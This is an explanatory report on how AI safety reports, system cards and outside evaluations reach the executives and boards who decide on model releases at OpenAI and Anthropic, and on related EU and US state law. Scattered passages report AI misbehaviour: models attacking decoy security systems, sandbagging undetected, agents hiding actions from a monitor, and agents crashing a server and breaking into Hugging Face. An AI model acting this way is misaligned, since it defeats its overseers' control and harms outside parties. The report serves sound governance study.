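# Independent safety reports in executive and board decisions to release AI models

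## What a safety report is and how it reaches the people who decide

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff test what the model can do, how someone might misuse it, and how well the company's protections work. Executives then decide whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, delay it for more work, or withhold it. They rely on a safety report, which describes the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harm, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, restricting access, and securing it against theft.

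*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company rules for severe risks, dates the first such policy to September 2023 and counts twelve by December 2025. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance by the developer, at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. The idea behind safety reports is much older than AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how ordinary risk management separates analysis (estimating how likely and how bad a harm is) from evaluation (judging whether that is acceptable). A safety report gives the analysts' findings to the people who make that judgement.

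### One model's route to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers on 3 September 2026. Four weeks earlier, the company had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, based on expert assessments and internal test results from the preceding days. The term comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework also has a "High" threshold, for models that significantly increase the danger from an existing route to such harm, whereas Critical models open a new route with no ready precedent. An example of Critical ability in cybersecurity is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

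OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra far outperformed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold.

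Under the framework, staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report. A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the limits of that evidence, and the residual risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Together they make up OpenAI's safety report. For Astra, the company's public evidence on safeguards included a refusal rate of 91.5% on attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also included a test that used decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. With cyber safeguards switched off for both models, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

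Both reports go to the safety advisory group, the senior staff who review safety reports and recommend a release decision to executives. At OpenAI, the group can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stricter conditions. It also considers marginal risk, the risk a release adds to the risk already posed by other available models. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI allows itself to relax its own requirements, provided it publicly acknowledges the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

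The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then accepts or rejects the residual risk. A board safety committee, made up of directors, oversees safety decisions and may have the power to delay or stop a release. OpenAI's committee can review decisions and require reports from the executives, but the framework gives the power to reverse a decision to the board itself.

It is harder to establish how closely Astra followed this route. OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but did not mention the advisory group's recommendation or any action by the board committee. The 2025 framework had no fully developed standard for safeguards at the Critical level and committed the company to halt development until it had one. OpenAI did pause some training, and in August it was preparing a new version of the framework, according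 to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By November, OpenAI had written in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, whereas the 2025 framework made such a review part of every covered deployment.

### Three documents with different readers

People often use "safety report" for any of three things. One is the internal safety report described above. The advisory group and the executives read it before the decision, as does the board committee if it asks for it. Other OpenAI employees can request a summary.

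A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, usually at release. Customers, researchers, journalists and officials read it after the release decision has been made. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day of release and kept amending it for weeks. On 9 September it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and on 22 September it corrected health-test scores that a misconfiguration had distorted. The company also disclosed unfavourable findings in the card, including that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that the model could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to. But the framework lets the company summarise or redact what it publishes, and outside readers cannot compare the card with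 what the executives saw. Some developers do not publish system cards at all, and Ziosi and colleagues call adoption uneven.

The remaining kind of document comes from outside the company, from external evaluators or reviewers. An evaluator tests the model itself, while a reviewer judges whether the tests in the developer's own safety report were good and whether its conclusions follow. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, evaluated Astra, and OpenAI included sections on their work in its own card. Transluce, another research group, has a role closer to a reviewer's. It will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to documents from the company's safety cases, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by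 evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions.

An outside evaluator's findings may also come in more than one version. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found, among other flaws, a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

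Confusing these documents leads readers to mistake an evaluator's name in a system card for approval of the release. An evaluator who looked for deceptive behaviour and found little has not judged whether the safeguards against cyberattack are sufficient. Unless someone asked for that judgment, nobody outside the company may have made it.

### Four decisions and two errors

An unrestricted release is the simplest outcome. It typically follows when test results stay below the thresholds and the advisory group sees no need for further action.

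A developer can restrict who gets a model, which functions they can use, or both. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. With GPT-6 Astra, it reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a group of testers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that other paying customers would get the model in stages and free users would not get it. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen protections.

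OpenAI did not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had not quite met the standard for staying within its permitted scope or for telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, which drew on the news agency AFP. OpenAI later described this as holding a model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which sounds like a delay. On 17 November, the company published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for a later version. In practice, the difference between delaying and withholding a model depends on whether anyone has written down what would have to change before release, so a safety report that recommends more work should specify those changes.

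A report should help its readers avoid both releasing a model that is not safe enough and withholding one that is. Withholding a safe model does harm because a model that finds flaws for attackers also finds them for defenders. Safeguards can also get in the way of useful work. OpenAI expected Astra's to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security work. Executives feel the effects of a delay at once, as the company loses revenue and falls behind competitors, while much of the harm from a bad release comes later and falls on people outside the company.

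A safety report needs more than a list of test scores, because the reader also needs to know in which direction the scores are likely to be wrong. OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound, since users may find better ways to draw out what a model can do. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Scores can also overstate the danger, because a model that produces dangerous results in a laboratory with every safeguard removed may pose little danger with the safeguards that customers would face.

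### Who prepares the evidence, and for whom

The main difficulty is that the people who decide cannot check the evidence themselves, and the people who prepare it usually work for them. For example, a director who learned on 1 September that Astra had never gone for the decoys would have needed to know how closely the test resembled the model's training, and whether the model could tell it was being tested, to judge that result. OpenAI published its clarification on those points eight days later. A specialist would have asked about them immediately, but the specialists closest to the evidence are company employees.

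At OpenAI, executives appoint the advisory group's members and its chair, and can decide without its participation. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had split up the team assessing catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leads all reported to its head of safety. In such an arrangement, a safety report can be biased without anyone being dishonest if staff know which answer their managers hope for.

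Independence is the usual remedy, and it comes in degrees. Five questions help show how independent an arrangement is: who appoints the people doing the work, who pays them, who controls what they can see, who can edit what they write, and who can publish it. The table gives typical answers, which a contract or a law can change.

| Who does the work | Appoints | Pays | Controls access | Can edit | Can publish |
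|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate team inside the company | Executives | Company | Executives | Executives | Company |
| Team reporting to the board | Board committee | Company, on a budget the board approves | Executives, unless the board orders otherwise | Board committee | Company |
| Paid outsider | Company | Company | Company, by contract | Outsider, with redactions by the company | Outsider, within the contract |
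| Unpaid outsider | Itself | Itself or its donors | Company, beyond what any user can see | Outsider, with redactions if it saw secrets | Outsider, within the terms of access |
| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | Company, unless a law compels access | Institute, with redactions it accepts | Institute |

A separate internal team sees more than other reviewers do, but it is the least free to discuss what it learns publicly. Having the team report to the board changes who can dismiss its head and who reads its findings first. OpenAI's framework describes no such team, and the board committee requests reports from the executives whose decisions it oversees.

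Concerns about outside evaluators' independence tend to focus on money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends protections used in financial auditing: public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before auditors can join a company they audited, limits on selling that company other services, and disclosure of financial ties. It also notes that the pool of experts is small and that many of them hold shares in the companies concerned. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) goes further and considers placing a fund between those who pay for evaluations and those who conduct them.

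An outsider who takes no money from a developer still needs access, and control over access may give the developer more influence than payment does. Developers decide who sees their models and in what form. Researchers who probe without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving reviewers access comparable to that of the developer's senior staff, and settling those rights before a review begins so that the company cannot narrow them once a finding looks worrying.

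Current practice falls short of that. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that four outside organisations, including Apollo Research, would work inside the company. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold material on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that standards for such work do not yet exist and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo got better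 publication terms than METR and Redwood had in the summer, because it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, whereas METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

A government institute does not depend on developers for its budget, and it can publish results they would not have chosen. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. On 28 September AISI published a study in which Astra strayed from safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to Thanh Niên. OpenAI and AISI ran different tests, so both statements may be accurate. But a director who had seen only OpenAI's comparison would have had no reason to suspect that other tests had the opposite result, and customers had been using Astra for more than three weeks when AISI's study came out.

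## Who receives the reports and who can stop a release

At OpenAI, two sets of rules determine who sees a safety report and who can act on it. The first is in the company's own Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025. The second comes from agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which OpenAI accepted in October 2025 in return for permission to change its legal structure. The agreements give the board's safety committee more power than the framework does.

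### OpenAI's procedure up to the chief executive

OpenAI applies the framework to any new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report covers the risks. Every frontier model meant for release qualifies. So does an AI agent that only employees will use, if it is a substantial advance on earlier systems. A change to an existing model can qualify too, such as publishing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The safety advisory group decides doubtful cases.

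The group also approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. They cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI removed political persuasion from the framework in 2025 and handles it through other policies, so the reports executives receive under the framework may not cover it.

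Staff then run automated tests. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent. They measure whether the model gives useful information and whether it can use tools, such as those for ordering materials online. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. The scores go into the Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to read them.

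The advisory group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, in which case it recommends safeguards if none are in place. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it can find that the model has not crossed a threshold and recommend no further action. It can also ask for more evidence, such as testing by human experts, a laboratory study or an outside assessment. Members consider how sound the tests were as well as the scores, and two competent groups could disagree about the same report.

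For a model over a threshold, staff then prepare the Safeguards Report. They choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it has to reach. Harm could come from a malicious user or from a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, and OpenAI needs a separate argument for each. For malicious users, OpenAI can argue that they cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, OpenAI can argue that the model cannot act alone, that it reliably follows instructions and human values, or that oversight and restricted permissions would stop it.

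OpenAI used to repeat the capability tests with the safeguards switched on, but it has replaced that method and now calls it flawed. Many safeguards carry over from one release to the next, and OpenAI expects most releases to need little new testing. This saves time, but evidence that a safeguard worked on one model may not apply to a stronger one, and the advisory group has to notice when the evidence no longer applies.

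The group next judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard OpenAI has not quantified. OpenAI expects the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible, which could make members reluctant to propose a long delay when a narrower restriction might be enough.

The recommendation goes to the chief executive or a delegate, who also determines the resources for the safety work. The chief executive appoints the group's members to renewable one-year terms and decides whether to renew them, while the chair has the final say within the group. OpenAI says its rule that executives may decide without the group prevents a "filibuster", in which the group blocks a release by never finishing its review. But the rule is not limited to cases of delay, so a chief executive could also use it to avoid an unwelcome finding.

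OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning, and to publishing its own reasons for major deployments. It does not promise to disclose disagreements between the group and the chief executive, so readers of a system card may be unable to tell whether a release followed the group's advice.

OpenAI's framework does not require the company to consult outsiders at any point. The group may ask for independent expert opinions, and OpenAI says it will arrange outside testing when it considers this warranted and can find suitable testers. Employees can report suspected violations of the framework, and the company commits to investigating them.

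Changes to the framework follow the same process. The advisory group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides. A chief executive who found a threshold inconvenient could therefore raise it, though the board could reverse the decision.

### The board committee since the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had investigated the company's plans for a year and a half. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the prioritisation of safety among the concessions his office won.

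Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that regards OpenAI's restructuring as a major loss for the public, goes through the agreements clause by clause. The nonprofit holds special shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe the company's board meetings.

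The framework, by contrast, gives the full board the power to reverse a decision. OpenAI had not updated that text by September 2026, so the framework did not describe the two separate boards or the committee's power to stop a release.

To reverse a decision, directors must first find out about it and then assemble a majority against the chief executive. If OpenAI had published a model's weights by then, a reversal would achieve little, because anyone could have kept a copy. Under an approval right, by contrast, the model stays unreleased until the committee agrees. According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements provided for such a right in a contract covering the company's actions on safety and security.

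OpenAI has not published that contract or the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions. Releasing a dangerous model presumably counts, but it is less clear whether the committee must approve decisions made during testing. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cyber tests three days later. Agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs. If the committee's approval right covers only releases, it had no veto over the decisions that led to the break-in.

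Except for Kolter, every director of the nonprofit also sits on the company's board. When the committee considers stopping a release, every member but Kolter is therefore overseeing a company they also direct. The agreements address this by requiring annual training on the two sets of duties. They also required OpenAI to have, by late October 2026, a second director who serves only the nonprofit. As of September, OpenAI had not named one. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and each runs a company that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer.

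Staffing is also in dispute. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the company must supply the nonprofit with the people and resources it reasonably needs. The campaign Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the nonprofit had hired people for grantmaking. The campaign also cites testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Taylor called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

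That testimony is weaker evidence than the campaign suggests, because Taylor was answering a question about safety research staff. The agreement on resources is also confidential, so the committee may have support that outsiders do not know about. Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance. Part-time directors can evidently refuse a release, but without analysts of their own they must rely on the executives to tell them what the model can do.

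Not For Private Gain also used public information to rate OpenAI's compliance with 20 provisions of the agreements. It rated five as compliant and eight as presumed compliant, in most cases because it knew of no breach. It rated one as partially met, one as uncertain, and two as not yet due. It considered three potentially breached: the duty to consider only the mission on safety questions, the supply of staff and resources, and the requirement that most company directors be independent. It rated the committee's power to halt releases as compliant because of Kolter's testimony. It only presumed that the committee's approval right was intact, because OpenAI has not revealed whether the contract is still in force. Because so many ratings rest on presumptions, they mainly show how little an outsider can verify. The campaign wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights would survive a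 sale of shares to the public, which the company is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

The attorneys general have some ways to check for themselves. OpenAI's leaders must meet regularly with Bonta's office, and the agreements let him hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. On 16 November 2026, he sued both the Foundation and the company under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing models despite evidence that it could not contain them. It also accuses the company of withholding detailed information about such incidents from his investigators.

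In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman argued that the lawsuit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports. No court has ruled on the allegations. If Bonta wins, a judge could order changes that OpenAI's board had the power to demand earlier.

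### Anthropic's Risk Reports and its Trust

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its equivalent policy the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) describes it as a comprehensive rewrite. Under this version, the company publishes Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all its deployed models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals.

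Reporting on all models together, rather than one launch at a time, can account for risks that several products pose in combination but none poses alone. However, if a new model comes out between reports, the latest report no longer covers everything customers can use. Version 3.3, effective 26 May 2026, refined the rules for updates on individual models outside the normal cycle.

Shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic had trouble with a system based only on thresholds. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to argue that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing misaligned goals. But Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it liked. It had therefore already promised to write a sabotage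 risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whatever it concluded about the threshold. This is sensible, because otherwise a borderline finding would determine whether decision-makers got a full analysis. Anthropic called the report it published for Opus 4.6 the external-facing version.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust gives Anthropic a form of oversight that OpenAI does not have. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they elect some of its directors. Version 3.2, effective 29 April 2026, lets the Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It also requires the company to brief the Trust regularly. These additions do not allow the Trust to stop a release, but they avoid a weakness in OpenAI's procedure, in which executives, or advisers appointed by them, decide whether to seek an outside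 opinion.

Anthropic also clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. The company could therefore decide to pause because of a serious danger identified in a Risk Report.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic can change the rules it has to follow. In 2024, it disclosed that it had completed a set of evaluations three days past its three-month interval, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It considered the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be true, but it is easier to believe when someone outside the company has examined the reasons. The Trust's new power to request reviews applies to Risk Reports.

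The table shows the main decisions at OpenAI under its 2025 framework and the later agreements, and the external review process that Anthropic introduced in 2026.

| Decision | Who writes | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | Must an outsider be heard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: has a model crossed a threshold? | Staff, in the Capabilities Report | Outside experts, if asked | Safety advisory group, subject to the chief executive | Chief executive; board | No |
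| OpenAI: release the model? | Staff, in both reports | Safety advisory group | Chief executive or delegate | Board; under the agreements, also the committee | No |
| OpenAI: change the framework? | Not specified | Safety advisory group | Chief executive or delegate | Board | No |
| Anthropic: obtain an external review of a Risk Report? | Anthropic writes the Risk Report | Not specified | The Trust can request a review | The Trust can reject a proposed reviewer | When a requested review goes ahead |

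### The framework OpenAI promised to revise

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. The company announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It does not appear to have published the new version by mid-November.

Not For Private Gain therefore argues that OpenAI improvised Astra's safeguards. Improvised safeguards can still be good, and OpenAI strengthened its protections before the release. But reviewers had no published Critical standard to compare the safeguards with, which made it harder to conclude that they fell short.

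In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. The campaign Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version that leaves out the commitment to halt development at the Critical level and the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Because California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the governance framework, the campaign doubts the company's commitment to practices that appear only in the older document.

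The campaign's objection that OpenAI "may" seek outside input under the governance framework is less convincing, because the Preparedness Framework also lets the company judge when outside testing is warranted.

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error and receives rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practices. Such a requirement would move the first formal decision from release to training, when a model can already do damage if it escapes its test environment.

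In November, OpenAI described a safety review before each stage of a model's development and use, and gave the Foundation board's committee an oversight role. That month it also took on Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that they would get access to unreleased models, source code and training data where their work required it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will have OpenAI's own researchers as its main audience. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of Altman's pledge in September to let outside evaluators see what employees see. The published terms, as ITPro and thezvi describe them, cover access and reporting but do not mention any requirement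 that OpenAI wait for an assessor's findings before it releases a model.

### Whether someone else should have a veto

Executives have a good claim to make the decision because they know the model, the customers and the consequences of delay better than a part-time director does, and they can act quickly when circumstances change. OpenAI's procedure includes a fast track for rapidly developing risks, in which the chair of the advisory group coordinates directly with the chief executive. Leaving the decision with one person also makes it clear who is responsible. If several bodies have to approve a release, each may assume that another has checked the evidence properly.

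A veto can also make a company too cautious. People who would have benefited from a useful model will rarely criticize the committee that blocked it, but the committee will certainly face criticism if it approves a model that causes a disaster. Its members may keep asking for more tests because asking carries little risk for them.

Chief executives, like directors, do not run the tests themselves. They rely on reports from staff who may hesitate to disappoint them. Directors could receive the same reports and question the same staff, which weakens the argument that the chief executive should decide because they know more. Speed matters mostly for stopping a dangerous model, so a company can let either the chief executive or the committee stop a model immediately, but require both to agree before releasing it. The chief executive would still be responsible for proposing the release and for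 the evidence behind it.

The strongest reason for a veto is the conflict of interest. OpenAI's chief executive answers for the commercial cost of a delay and also appoints the advisers who might ask for one. OpenAI's agreements address this problem by requiring directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety, but this is hard to enforce because nobody can observe a director's motives. Appointing more directors who serve only the nonprofit would be easier to verify.

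The usefulness of a veto also depends on the information the committee has. Kolter testified that the committee had caused further delays by asking for more data before its final review, so the power to demand evidence can slow a release even when nobody votes against it. To use that power well, the committee needs someone on its own staff who can read a Safeguards Report and notice what is missing.

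For models below every threshold, executive approval with later review by the board is probably enough. The case for requiring the committee's prior approval is much stronger for a model at the High or Critical level, because a mistake could kill thousands of people and reversing the decision afterwards might not help. The company could set a deadline to keep the committee from delaying a decision indefinitely. If the committee needed longer, it would have to tell the full board what evidence it was waiting for, and the model would stay unreleased until the committee had an answer.

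## What the law requires companies to report and directors to know

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of the procedures described so far and can change them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have laws on what developers must report about their most capable models, although some have yet to take effect. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also have a much older duty to monitor serious risks to the business. These rules determine which documents must exist by the time a developer releases a model and, less consistently, who has to read them. None of them requires the developer to wait for a government's approval before release.

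### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies can meet those duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's chapter on severe risks.

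Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment and write a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The report must justify the release by explaining why the risk is acceptable and what safety margin the company has left for flawed tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company made its decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. OpenAI's public statement that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk would be only the conclusion of such a justification.

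The company also has to supply its evidence, including all test results relevant to the risks, a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards, and the known limits of those safeguards. For each relevant test, it provides at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection keeps a company from showing the regulator only its most reassuring examples. But each company defines its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the AI Office may receive a thorough argument that relies on a lenient standard.

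The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on sale, with only the redactions that national security law requires. If the Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late. The company must still send its justification for release without delay, so it needs to have that argument ready at launch even if much of the evidence follows later.

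Signatories to the Code must involve independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is no more dangerous than another that has already been through the process. The second is for a company that searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. That company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The Code also gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum length for most evaluations, so a developer that ran a full public call and then gave evaluators that long would need to start about eight weeks before its decision.

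An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. The developer can still pay the evaluator a fee, and the Code does not limit how much of an evaluator's income can come from one developer. The developer attaches any available evaluators' reports to its own, within confidentiality limits, and the evaluators keep control over publication.

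The Code is less demanding about the board. Signatories must assign oversight of risk management to the board or another suitable independent body. They can do this by giving the job to a board committee, having an executive from outside research and product development monitor the work, and making someone responsible for assuring the board that the process is adequate. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive appoints the safety advisory group and is also responsible for the company's products. A board could follow the Code's arrangement without reading any Model Reports, because the Code leaves approval of the reports to each company's procedures.

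### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack largely unsupervised, or escaping control.

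The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it tests for these risks and uses the results in release decisions. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company can include all of this in its system card. If no outsiders took part, it can comply by saying so. The California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis describes an earlier version of the bill that also required annual outside audits from 2030, a date that would have given the young auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped that requirement before passing the law.

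SB 53 does not require anyone to show the risk assessments to the board, but it gives employees who assess or manage these risks a way to reach directors. A large developer must let these employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger, or that it has broken the law. The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except those accused of wrongdoing. This is useful in an emergency, but a test result that is merely worrying might never reach the board this way.

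Developers also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. A break-in that injures nobody, such as the one at Hugging Face, qualifies only if it causes catastrophic harm or involves a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. This makes the commitments in a framework enforceable, but it may also discourage companies from making them. Nine of the twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include conditions for halting deployment. SB 53 does not require such conditions, so a company that wrote them into its California framework would take on a legal risk that a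 competitor with a vaguer framework could avoid.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework with SB 53 and the EU Code in mind. It covers harmful manipulation, one of four risks that every signatory of the EU Code must assess, whereas the older Preparedness Framework no longer covers political persuasion. A director who received only the reports required by the older framework could therefore miss a risk that OpenAI has to analyse for a regulator.

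New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows SB 53, including the requirement to publish a transparency report by the time of release. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office before operating a frontier model in New York, and must pay a share of the office's costs. The statement is a registration rather than a safety review, since it identifies the company, its owners and its contacts.

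New York's RAISE Act does not require an outside evaluator or a report to the board. The final version also omits the whistleblower protections and outside audits that were in earlier drafts (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The new office can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), so the requirements could grow.

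Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, and most of it takes effect in January 2027. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit them every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act and whether its internal compliance controls are effective. Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a model, though McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, says this duty also starts in 2028.

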